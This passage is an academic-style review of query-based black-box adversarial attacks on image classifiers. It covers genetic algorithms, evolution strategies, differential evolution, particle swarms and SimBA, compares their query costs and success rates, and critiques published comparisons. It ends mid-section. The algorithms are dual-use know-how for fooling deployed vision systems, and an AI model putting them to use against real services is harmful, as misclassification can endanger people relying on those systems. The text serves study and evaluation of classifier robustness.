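# Evolutionary and other search-based black-box attacks on image classifiers: query cost and success rate

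## The attack problem and how attacks are scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a small change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make them choose the wrong class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure that produces it an attack. This weakness matters most where a wrong label does damage. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of traffic-sign recognition in self-driving cars.

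Most early work studied the white-box setting, in which the attacker has full access to the network. Such an attacker can compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how quickly the classifier's error grows as that value rises, and can then change all the pixels at once to increase the error. Companies that sell image recognition seldom publish their networks, so other work studies the black-box setting, in which the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks. Some of these attacks build adversarial examples on a substitute network, which may also fool the target. Query-based attacks use the target's outputs, and some hybrid attacks do both.

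### The constrained problem

Write the original image as x, a list of d pixel values between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The classifier f gives each class k a score f_k(x) and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose it chooses y, and y is correct. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state the attacker's task as a search for an image x′ that meets these conditions:

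- the chosen class changes: arg max_k f_k(x′) ≠ y
- x′ stays near x: ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε, where ε is the distortion limit and p names the distance in use
- x′ is still a valid image: every value lies in [0, 1].

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the altered image x′ to any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and needs arg max_k f_k(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder because any other wrong class counts as a failure.

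Most small changes to an image don't change its predicted label, so the label alone gives a search little guidance. Score-based attacks therefore usually try to reduce the margin, f_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x′), which is the true class's score minus the highest other score. If the scores are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.50. A change that moves the scores to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 leaves the label the same but lowers the margin to 0.30, so the attacker keeps it. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. For a targeted attack, the equivalent quantity is the highest score outside the target class t minus the score of t.

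Some attacks set no limit on distortion in advance and instead look for the smallest change that misleads the classifier. Such an attack should always succeed given enough distortion, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting the size of the change rather than the success rate, or else stating a fixed threshold and counting any larger change as a failure.

### What the classifier returns

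A network's last layer produces logits, which are raw scores that can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the margin changes sign at the same point on either scale, but its size differs. In this example it is 1.0 in logits and 0.42 in probabilities. When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and a service that rounds them may hide small improvements that the logits would show. An attack that uses either logits or probabilities is score-based, while a label-only attack uses only the predicted class.

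Many commercial services fall between the two. Suya and colleagues cite Google's Cloud Vision service, which uses tens of thousands of labels, so there is little reason for it to return a score for every one. They found only one attack in their survey designed for a service that returns scores for just the top few classes.

Attacks generally need more queries when the classifier reveals less of its output. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and adapted one basic method to each level of access. With all the probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2 per cent of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6 per cent and needed a median of 49,624. With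 only the label, it succeeded on 90 per cent and needed a median of 2.7 million, though this test used 100 images and the others used 1,000. Methods have improved a great deal since then, but a gap remains. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only ones need thousands.

Part of that gap reflects how much effort has gone into developing attacks for each setting. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to use only the top class's score, and an existing label-only attack mostly beat it despite having less information.

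### Three ways to measure the change

Suppose a grey image has four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. One change, A, raises the first pixel by 0.2. Another, B, moves every pixel by 0.1, some up and some down.

| | New values | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

L0 distance is the number of values that changed. L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, which for B is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. L∞ distance is the largest single change. An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows B but not A, and an L0 limit of 1 does the reverse. Their L2 distances are equal. Because x′ must also be a valid image, the last pixel, which starts at 0.9, can rise by only 0.1, however large ε is.

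L0 doesn't measure how much a pixel changes, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out. For colour images, it also depends on whether a paper counts pixels or their separate red, green and blue values. Repainting one pixel can add three to L0 if a paper counts values, but only one if it counts pixels. None of these distances captures what a person would notice, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) left the search for a better one to future work.

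### Image size and tiling

Much of the evidence on black-box attacks comes from two datasets of small images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 784 values per image (28 × 28 × 1). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 values per image (32 × 32 × 3).

Papers often write ε as a fraction of 255 because image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used limits of 8/255 (about 0.03) in L∞ and 1.0 in L2 for CIFAR-10. These limits allow different images, so a success rate under one can't be used in place of a success rate under the other. For example, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 meets the L∞ limit, but the change has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is well over the L2 limit.

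The search also grows with image size. An attacker who measures how each value affects the score by nudging one value at a time needs one query per value, plus one for the unchanged image. That takes 785 queries for MNIST, 3,073 for CIFAR-10, and 268,204 for an ImageNet photograph at 299 × 299 × 3, and provides the information for only a single step.

Attackers usually reduce the number of values they must choose by tiling. They divide the image into square blocks and change every pixel in a block by the same amount, which reduces the number of values by a factor of k² for blocks of side k. With 4 × 4 blocks, a CIFAR-10 image needs 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 values and an MNIST image needs 7 × 7 = 49. Upsampling also reduces the number of values. The attacker searches for a small perturbation, say 8 × 8 × 3, and enlarges it to full size by interpolation, which produces smooth transitions instead of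 the hard edges of tiling.

Tiling works because neighbouring pixels tend to influence the classifier in similar ways. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by averaging the true gradient within each tile and comparing the direction of the result with the original. The two stayed fairly well aligned even when the tiles were large. The finding may hold less well for smaller images. A 4 × 4 tile covers 1/64 of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1/5,000 of a photograph 299 pixels wide, so on the small image it is more likely to group pixels that have little in common. Tiling also rules out every perturbation with finer detail than the tiles. The smaller search space is quicker to explore, but as Chen and colleagues warned, it may contain no successful attack.

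### Queries, budgets and success rates

A query is one evaluation of the target classifier on one image, so a batch of 70 images counts as 70 queries even if the attacker sends them together. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that one iteration of an attack may use several queries, so iteration counts are not a safe substitute for query counts. For example, *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) allowed 600 rounds with 70 candidate images in each, for a maximum of 42,000 queries.

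The query budget is the most queries an attack may spend on one image before it counts as failed. Real attackers usually face such limits because services cap the rate of requests, charge for them, and may flag suspicious activity. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a million queries to one commercial image filter would cost about $2,400. Suya and colleagues describe one exception, in which an attacker holds an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware and can query it without limit.

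Success rate is the share of correctly classified test images that the attack turns into misclassified ones within the distortion limit and query budget. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues correctly classified 92.6 per cent of the 10,000 test images, or 9,260. If an attack fools the network on 8,334 of those, its success rate is 90 per cent. Dividing by all 10,000 images would give 83 per cent, and also counting the 740 images that the network already got wrong as successes would raise that to nearly 91 per cent. Dong and colleagues divide by the whole test set for targeted attacks, so targeted and untargeted success rates can have different denominators even within one paper.

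The distortion limit can affect success rates more than any other difference between attacks. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested score-based attacks on an ImageNet classifier at a range of L∞ limits. At 1/255 no method succeeded on more than 31 per cent of images. At 32/255 every method reached 100 per cent except one, which reached 79 per cent, so a comparison at that limit alone would have shown almost no difference between the methods.

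Zheng and colleagues summarise each attack by its success rate and its average and median number of queries, which are the customary figures. A curve holds more. Let M be the number of correctly classified test images and let q_i be the number of queries an attack needs to fool image i, with q_i infinite if it never does. The success rate at budget b is then

S(b) = (number of images with q_i ≤ b) / M.

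Plotted against b, this gives the result for every budget up to the largest one tested. The figures below are invented.

| Query budget | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, success rate | 45% | 66% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Attack B, success rate | 10% | 40% | 70% | 94% | 98% |

The curves cross at 1,000 queries. A paper that tested both attacks only at 10,000 queries would report success rates of 98 per cent for B and 75 per cent for A, and its results would favour B. But an attacker limited to 500 queries would do far better with A. Adding each attack's average query count would not be enough to choose between them, particularly if the average excludes the images on which the attack failed.

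Attacks' success curves do cross in practice. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compared white-box attacks under L∞ and found that an established method led slightly for the first few queries, but the newer attack overtook it after about ten. The paper's curves use the best settings for each query budget, so they show each attack at its strongest. More commonly, researchers run an attack once with a large budget and read the results for smaller budgets from that run, which can understate how well an attack performs at those budgets if its schedule depends on the total. For instance, the method of Andriushchenko and colleagues makes its changes smaller on a schedule scaled to the budget, so a run planned for 10,000 queries differs from the one its designers would choose for 1,000.

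*STROKE* (2026) still uses curves of this kind, plotting success against query budget. It also states which rival results come from new runs, with the same images, hardware and query counting, and which are copied from an earlier paper. Copied figures deserve less weight because any of the choices described above may differ between the two papers.

### Terms from evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a set of candidate solutions, called the population, and improves it over repeated rounds, called generations. In an attack, each candidate is usually an altered copy of the same original image. The algorithm ranks candidates by a number called fitness, which is often the margin. Lapid and colleagues add a distortion penalty to the margin, so lower fitness is better.

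The two main ways to create new candidates are mutation and crossover. Mutation makes a random change to one candidate, for example by shifting the colour of a patch. Crossover combines two parents, for example by swapping a stretch of pixels between them. Elitism copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, so the best fitness found so far never gets worse. An evolution strategy is an evolutionary method that randomly mutates a parent, or samples from a probability distribution that it adjusts as it goes, and then selects among the results.

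Random search, which Andriushchenko and colleagues trace to work by Rastrigin in 1963, holds a single image, proposes one random change at a time, and keeps the change only if the objective improves. Each proposal builds on the best image so far, whereas plain random sampling would start afresh every time. An evolution strategy that holds one parent, makes one mutated child, and keeps the child only when it is better is random search.

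## The case for evolving candidate images

Researchers who favour evolutionary attacks argue that these attacks need no gradient, that the attacker can search more widely with several candidate images than with one, and that the candidates can be evaluated in parallel.

Gradient estimation compares the scores of nearly identical images, so it can fail when a service rounds its scores or compresses each image before classifying it. An evolutionary attack makes larger changes and only has to identify the better candidates. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument to explain why its attack should work on classifiers that mask their gradients, and Lapid and colleagues make the same case for theirs. But random search doesn't use gradients either, so although the argument favors avoiding gradient estimation, it doesn't justify keeping a population of candidates.

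If the claim about exploration held, it would justify using a population. A search on a single image that accepts only improvements can get stuck. Suppose that darkening a cat's ear and brightening the background each raise the margin slightly on their own but lower it together. A search that tries one change at a time will reject both and never reach the combination. A population can keep a slightly worse candidate for a few generations, which leaves time to find the other change. Crossover can also combine changes from two candidates. If changing the top of the image lowers the margin from 0.50 to 0.35 in one candidate, and changing the bottom lowers it from 0.50 to 0.38 in another, a child with both changes would have a margin of 0.23, provided that the two effects are additive.

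Scoring each new candidate uses queries, and a single-image search could often find the same two changes one after the other. The benefit of keeping several candidates also depends on how strongly the algorithm favors the best one. If nearly all the children descend from it, the others contribute little, however many there are.

Running candidates in parallel saves time. Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021) timed their evolutionary attack, EvoBA, on a laptop without a graphics processor and compared it with SimBA, which tries one random change at a time. EvoBA took 1.91 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and SimBA took 26.15. Their average query counts were much closer, at about 179 and 207, so most of the difference came from the time per query. Running candidates in parallel probably explains much of that, although the two programs may also differ in efficiency.

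But batching doesn't reduce the query count, and a service that charges per image will charge for every candidate. An attacker with many images to alter can also fill the same batches by running a sequential attack on all of them at once. Parallel evaluation therefore helps most when the attacker wants to alter a single image quickly.

### A genetic algorithm for targeted attacks

GenAttack is a genetic algorithm, which is an evolutionary algorithm that relies on both crossover and mutation. It makes targeted attacks under an L∞ limit and uses the class probabilities. For a target class t, the fitness of a candidate x′ is

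F(x′) = log f_t(x′) − log Σ_{k≠t} f_k(x′).

A higher fitness is better. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the fitness is the log-odds of the target class, log(f_t / (1 − f_t)). A target probability of 0.018 gives a fitness of about −4, 0.27 gives about −1, and 0.5 gives 0. The fitness can be negative even when the attack succeeds. With ten classes, for example, a target probability of 0.4 may be the highest, which gives a fitness of about −0.4.

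The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Create N candidates by adding a random number between −ε and ε to every value of the original image.
2. Submit the candidates to the classifier and calculate their fitness.
3. Stop if the classifier assigns the fittest candidate to class t.
4. Copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation (elitism).
5. For each of the other N − 1 places, draw two parents at random, with fitter candidates more likely to be drawn.
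6. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover).
7. Give each of the child's values a small chance ρ of mutation, which adds a random number between −αε and αε.
8. Clip the child so that no value lies more than ε from the original, and return to step 2.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues used a population of six, with ρ = 0.05 and α = 1. Mutation therefore changes about 154 of the 3,072 values in each CIFAR-10 child and about 39 of the 784 in each MNIST child. They kept the population small because each extra candidate requires another query in every generation.

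In step 5, the chance of drawing candidate i is a softmax of the fitnesses:

P(i) = exp(F_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(F_j / τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the best candidates. At τ = 1, a candidate with a fitness of −1 is 20 times as likely to become a parent as one with a fitness of −4. At τ = 0.1, a candidate is 148 times as likely to become a parent as one whose fitness is 0.5 lower. The instructions that Alzantot supplies with the code use τ = 0.1 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a population of four instead of the paper's six. At that temperature, the best candidate will often be both parents of a child. Crossover between two copies of the same image changes nothing, so the child is a mutated copy of that candidate. Unless the candidates are almost equally fit, GenAttack then behaves much like a search with a single parent and a few children.

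### An error in the printed crossover rule

Alzantot and colleagues write that a child takes each value from the first parent with probability p and from the second with probability 1 − p, where

p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂).

This works when both fitnesses are positive, but the log-odds are negative whenever the target probability is below one half, which covers most of a targeted search. If the first parent has a fitness of −4 and the second −1, then p = −4 / −5 = 0.8, so the child takes four-fifths of its values from the worse parent. If the fitnesses have opposite signs, p isn't a valid probability; for example, fitnesses of 1 and −2 give p = −1.

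The code in the UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's repository for *GenAttack* (2018) divides each parent's softmax selection probability by the sum of the two, instead of using this formula. With fitnesses of −4 and −1, the better parent supplies about 95 per cent of the values at τ = 1 and almost all of them at τ = 0.1. The paper's wording supports the code's version, since it calls p and 1 − p "selection probabilities" just before the formula. The formula is most likely a mistake in the paper, and it doesn't affect the results if the experiments used the same code. But anyone who rebuilds GenAttack from the paper alone would get a worse attack.

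The repository also differs from the paper in smaller ways. The published algorithm checks only whether the fittest candidate has reached the target class, while the code stops when any candidate does. The code starts by changing only the share of values set by the mutation rate, rather than every value as in the published algorithm.

### GenAttack's results against ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, which estimates gradients by slightly raising and lowering pixel values. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet, with a random target class for each image. They reported median query counts for successful attacks only.

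| Dataset | L∞ limit | ZOO success | ZOO queries | GenAttack success | GenAttack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

On these figures, GenAttack needed about 2,100 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST and 2,600 times fewer on CIFAR-10. These ratios are misleading if ZOO's count includes queries it made after fooling the classifier.

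The paper describes the counts as the queries "necessary for success", which suggests that they stop at the first success, but it says explicitly that counts stop there only for a separate ImageNet comparison with two newer attacks. ZOO's released code, *ZOO Attack*, builds on a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest L2 change. An attack of this type keeps running after it fools the classifier so that it can shrink the change. ZOO's original CIFAR-10 settings allow up to nine searches of 1,000 iterations, each with a different balance between distortion and misclassification, for a maximum of 2,304,000 queries at 256 per iteration. The median in the table is 90 per cent of this maximum, as one would expect if the counts cover the whole procedure.

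A separate test of ZOO supports this. In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on the same network designs. Depending on the settings, ZOO needed a mean of 13,325 to 35,738 queries to first succeed on MNIST and 10,015 to 25,538 on CIFAR-10. They gave ZOO fewer values to search, a quarter of the original number on MNIST and a sixteenth on CIFAR-10. But a smaller search space reduced their own attack's queries by only 35 to 40 per cent on these datasets, far too little to explain the gap.

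ZOO's query counts on the small images therefore almost certainly include many queries made after its first success. Comparing GenAttack's medians with the figures from Tu and colleagues reduces its advantage to between 12 and 36 times. That estimate is rough, because it compares medians with means and the two groups used different images, but it is much more believable than a factor of 2,000.

The distortion limits also favour GenAttack. Alzantot and colleagues set them to match the average L∞ distance of ZOO's successful images, but ZOO minimises L2. If GenAttack's changes to a CIFAR-10 image are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, their L2 distance is about 1.6. In ZOO's original targeted tests, its final CIFAR-10 images had an average L2 distance of about 0.4. Some of ZOO's extra queries therefore went towards making the change smaller, which this comparison doesn't take into account.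 However, reaching a given L2 distance needn't take millions of queries. Tu and colleagues set an L2 threshold for each dataset, and ZOO needed a mean of at most 47,343 queries to meet it on MNIST and 25,568 on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, ZOO's count of more than two million queries is more plausible, since Tu and colleagues measured a mean of 2.2 million queries to first success. However, their version of ZOO succeeded on 76 per cent of images, compared with 18 per cent in the GenAttack tests.

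ZOO was also a weak baseline by then. Tu and colleagues' attack, AutoZOOM, estimates the gradient from random directions instead of one value at a time. It needed a mean of 510 to 2,466 queries to first succeed on MNIST and 259 to 2,049 on CIFAR-10, about the same range as GenAttack. On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues found that GenAttack needed a median of 11,081 queries, compared with 13,099 for AutoZOOM and 14,737 for the gradient-estimating attack by Ilyas and colleagues.

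Even that small lead depended on two additions to the genetic algorithm. GenAttack evolved a smaller perturbation, 96 pixels wide, and enlarged it to fit the photograph. It also reduced the rate and size of its mutations whenever 100 generations passed without progress. Without these additions it still succeeded on every image, but the median query count rose to 97,493, far more than either competing attack needed. The results show that a genetic algorithm can compete with gradient estimation once both search a smaller space, but not that evolution itself saves queries.

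### A larger population with square mutations

QuEry Attack, which Lapid and colleagues introduced in 2022, holds 70 candidates instead of six and makes untargeted attacks. It minimises

fitness(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖₂,

which is the margin in logits plus a penalty for distortion. Lapid and colleagues added the penalty because most of their successful images lay at the edge of the permitted region, and they wanted to favour images closer to the original.

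They set λ = 1 for every dataset, so the strength of the penalty depends on image size. At an L∞ limit of 12/255, changing every pixel value by the full limit adds about 2.6 to the fitness of a CIFAR-10 candidate and about 24 to that of a photograph 299 pixels wide. On large images, a candidate can therefore rank well by staying near the original, even if it confuses the classifier less.

The attack starts from images with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts the value of each colour channel by either ε or −ε. Lapid and colleagues took this idea from the random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that convolutional networks, which slide small square filters across an image, are particularly sensitive to such patterns.

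The mutations come from the same source. Each one picks a random square, adds either 2ε or −2ε to each of its colour channels, and clips the result to the permitted range. Since every value already lies within ε of the original, this always leaves it exactly ε above or below the original, which is the largest change permitted.

The side of the square is √(p × height × width), rounded to a whole number. The proportion p starts at 0.1, which gives a square about 10 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, and halves after 40, 200, 800 and 4,000 queries, and again later. Lapid and colleagues adapted this schedule from an attack that tests one image at a time, and it fits a population of 70 less well. The initial population uses 70 queries, so if the program follows the schedule as written, p has already halved before the first mutation and the largest squares never appear.

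QuEry Attack chooses each parent by tournament, picking 25 of the 70 candidates at random and taking the fittest. A tournament uses only the ranking, so negative fitness values don't cause the trouble they cause in GenAttack's printed crossover rule. But a tournament of this size selects very strongly. If the 25 are all different, the best candidate has a 36 per cent chance of taking part, and it wins whenever it does. About 90 per cent of parents come from the top five. The other 65 candidates are mostly trials that the attack discards after one generation, so the search is narrower than a population of 70 suggests.

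The two parents then exchange some pixels by two-point crossover. The algorithm lays out each image as one long list, picks two positions at random, and swaps everything between them. Because neighbouring entries in the list come from the same row, this usually swaps a horizontal band. Lapid and colleagues also tried single-point crossover, but it performed worse.

Each pair of parents adds three images to the next generation: one unmutated child and mutated versions of both children. Twenty-three pairs produce 69 images, and the best candidate from the previous generation brings the total to 70. A third of the new images therefore come from crossover alone. Strong selection makes it likely that parents will be nearly identical later in a run, and when they are, querying the crossover-only images gives the attacker very little information.

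QuEry Attack's square mutations and striped starting images both came from a random search method that works on a single image, which also makes it harder to attribute the attack's performance to its population. A fair test of the evolutionary part would compare the two methods using the same patterns and starting images.

### One parent with many children

EvoBA is much simpler. It holds one parent, which starts as the original image, and in each generation it does the following:

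1. Pick a pixel at random.
2. Make G copies of the parent and give that same pixel a different random colour in each one.
3. Submit the copies to the classifier in turn, and stop if it misclassifies one.
4. Otherwise, make the copy with the lowest probability for the true class the new parent.

EvoBA can change several pixels per generation, but Ilie and colleagues mostly used one. They designed it to keep L0 small, so it does not limit how much a pixel changes. It has no crossover, and it needs only the top class and its probability because it stops as soon as the top class changes.

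All the children in an EvoBA generation recolour the same pixel, so each generation compares colours at that pixel rather than different parts of the image. If the generation size G is 30, EvoBA uses 30 queries on each location before it moves to the next, even when the pixel has almost no effect on the classifier.

EvoBA also replaces the parent every time, even if every child is worse. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.62 for the parent and 0.63 for the best child, the child still becomes the new parent. In principle this can help the search escape a dead end. With 30 random colours, at least one will usually not raise the probability, so the losses are likely to be small. The drawback is that every generation changes the image, whether or not the change helps.

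The published figures fit this account closely. On CIFAR-10, with 30 children per generation, EvoBA used an average of 178.56 queries. One query scores the original image, and the remaining 177.56 make up 5.92 generations, each of which recolours one pixel. At three colour values per pixel, that gives about 17.8 changed values, close to the average L0 distance (the number of changed values) of 17.67 that Ilie and colleagues report. If EvoBA had rejected unhelpful generations, this number would probably have been lower.

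The same calculation works on the other datasets. On MNIST, where each pixel has one value, 301.4 queries at ten per generation imply 30.0 changed values, compared with the reported 29.32. On ImageNet, 1,242.4 queries at 15 per generation imply 248.3, compared with the reported 247.3. The reported figures are slightly lower each time, as expected if the attack occasionally picks the same pixel twice.

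This link between queries and distortion also limits how much of the query budget the attack can use. Ilie and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image and up to 100 changed values. Each generation changes three values, so the attack reaches the L0 limit after about 34 generations, or roughly 1,020 queries, and would almost never use the rest of its budget.

### Adapting the size and direction of mutations

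The standard notation for evolution strategies shows whether a parent can survive into the next generation. In a (1,30) strategy, one parent has 30 children and the best child always replaces the parent, as in EvoBA. In a (1+30) strategy, the parent competes with its children and survives if none is better. The simplest version, (1+1), has one parent and one child.

Let m be the current perturbation, written as a list of n numbers. The (1+1) strategy proposes

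m′ = m + σz,

where z is a list of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is the step size. As in any random search, the new perturbation replaces m only if it scores better. The strategy adds a rule for changing σ.

The one-fifth rule adjusts σ so that about one proposal in five succeeds. Very small steps succeed nearly half the time, because a tiny random move is about as likely to help as to hurt, but each success brings little improvement. Very large steps almost always fail. A common version multiplies σ by a factor a > 1 after a success and divides it by a^(1/4) after a failure. One success then offsets four failures, so σ settles where one proposal in five succeeds. The rule needs no extra queries, because it uses only results the search already has.

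The (1+1) strategy still treats every direction alike. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also tries to learn which directions are promising. In place of a fixed set of candidates, it keeps a probability distribution with three parts: a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C. Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw λ candidates, x_i = m + σy_i, where each y_i comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance C. (Here λ is a number of candidates, not QuEry Attack's penalty.)
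2. Score the candidates and rank them.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best ones, usually the top half.
4. Update C to make the moves that produced the best candidates more likely, and adjust σ. If the mean keeps moving in the same direction, σ grows. If successive moves cancel out, σ shrinks.

The covariance matrix records which values should change together. Suppose that brightening two neighbouring pixels pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, but brightening only one has little effect. Candidates that brighten both will rank highly, so the covariance between the two pixels will rise, and later candidates will tend to brighten or darken them together. A strategy that draws each value independently would have to find that combination again every time.

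Storing this information for a perturbation with n values takes an n × n matrix. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its matrix has 3,072² = 9,437,184 entries. Because the matrix is symmetric, only about 4.7 million of these need to be learned. The full matrix takes up about 75 megabytes, and the work needed to sample from the distribution grows roughly with the cube of n. A modern computer can manage this for CIFAR-10, but for a photograph 299 pixels wide, the matrix would have 72 billion entries and take up about 575 gigabytes. Some versions keep only the diagonal, which reduces the 9.4 million entries for CIFAR-10 to 3,072, but they can't learn which pixels should change together.

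Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, avoided the problem by tiling. They evolved perturbations of 32 × 32 × 3 values for ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, so each value covered a block of 7 × 7 pixels. CMA-ES therefore had 3,072 values to search, the same number as for an untiled CIFAR-10 image. They allowed up to 400 generations of 25 candidates, or 10,000 queries.

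Even the full query budget is small next to the 4.7 million numbers in the covariance matrix C, and most attacks ended long before they used it up. At an L∞ limit of 0.05, successful untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a standard network, took an average of 281 queries, or about 11 generations. If each generation updates C from its best 12 candidates, an average attack used little more than 130 candidates to estimate C in a space with 3,072 dimensions. That can hardly have been enough to show much about which pixels work together. In these easier attacks, CMA-ES probably gained more from averaging several good candidates and adjusting its step size than from the covariance matrix.

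Qiu and colleagues found that CMA-ES succeeded more often than the (1+1) strategy and hypothesized that its population explores better. The two algorithms also differ in how they move the mean, adjust the step size and choose directions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the population.

Evolution and gradient estimation are also less distinct than the case for evolution suggests. Qiu and colleagues point out that an evolution strategy that samples around a point and moves towards the better samples is in effect following an approximate gradient. CMA-ES never calculates a gradient explicitly, but its mean moves in a direction inferred from differences in score.

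### Using the differences between candidates

In differential evolution, the population determines the size of the moves. To create a new candidate, the algorithm picks three existing ones, a, b and c, and calculates

v = a + F(b − c),

where F is a fixed number, often 0.5. The new candidate then competes with one member of the population and replaces it if it is better. At first the candidates are scattered, so the differences between them are large and the search makes big jumps. As they gather around a good solution, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. The algorithm needs no separate rule for the step size, but it does need a population that remains varied. If all the candidates become identical, b − c is zero and the search stops.

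The best-known use of this method is the one-pixel attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the row and column of a pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. If three candidates place their pixels in columns 10, 20 and 14, the new candidate's pixel goes in column 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The rows and colours follow the same rule, and the attack uses no crossover.

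Evolution suits one-pixel attacks well because a population can test many locations at once. A gradient shows the effect of changing each pixel slightly, but the attacker needs to find one pixel to change completely, and the best location may be far from the current one. However, the restriction to one pixel makes the task hard, and Lapid and colleagues note that the attack sometimes needs thousands of queries. They also describe an attack that uses differential evolution and CMA-ES to evolve visible scratches. Both examples support a narrower case for evolution, that it can search over positions and shapes, for which a gradient may be of little use.

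*On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (2023) introduced two attacks based only on differential evolution and tested them on five image classifiers. Both were more effective than BMI-FGSM, which combines a search algorithm with approximate gradients. One attack is designed only to fool the classifier. The other is also designed to change as little of the image as possible, and it produced subtler changes but took longer. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and they cover effectiveness and running time, so they give little guidance on query cost.

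AdversarialPSO, by Mosli, Wright and colleagues, uses particle swarm optimisation, a relative of evolutionary search in which candidates move instead of being replaced. Each candidate, or particle, has a position x, which is an altered image, and a velocity v, which is the change it will make next. The standard update is

v ← wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v,

where p is the best position that this particle has reached, g is the best that any particle has reached, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights. The first term keeps the particle moving in its current direction, the second pulls it back towards its own best image, and the third pulls it towards the best image in the swarm. A large c₂ makes the particles gather quickly around the leader, while a large c₁ keeps them spread out for longer. Every move of every particle costs one query,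 so a swarm that stays spread out explores more of the space but spends more of its budget away from the best image found so far.

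## The case for random and greedy search on a single image

An attack that keeps only one candidate image can build on each success immediately. If the second query lowers the margin, the third starts from the improved image. QuEry Attack uses 70 queries per generation before any result affects the next candidates. With the same 70 queries, a single-image search can test 70 changes in sequence, each added to the earlier changes that worked.

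Supporters of single-image search add that it has little to tune, which helps because an attacker who doesn't know the target can only compare settings by using up queries on it. They also argue that success depends mostly on choosing a good type of change to make to the image, so the search that applies it can be very simple.

### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code. It needs a fixed step size and a set of directions, each of which is a pattern of change to the image. The directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has an L2 length of 1 and is at right angles to all the others. SimBA then repeats these steps until the classifier changes its answer:

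1. Pick a random direction that the attack hasn't used yet.
2. Add the direction, multiplied by the step size, to the current image and query the classifier.
3. If the true class's probability falls, keep the change and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, subtract the same amount instead, query again, and keep that change if the probability falls.
5. If neither change helps, leave the image as it was and discard the direction.

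Suppose the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.62. If adding a direction to the image raises that probability to 0.64 and subtracting the direction lowers it to 0.59, SimBA keeps the subtraction. The probability changes almost linearly over a small enough step, so if a step raises it, the opposite step usually lowers it.

The final distortion is easy to calculate. Let s be the step size and q₁, …, q_n the directions of the n accepted steps. The perturbation is

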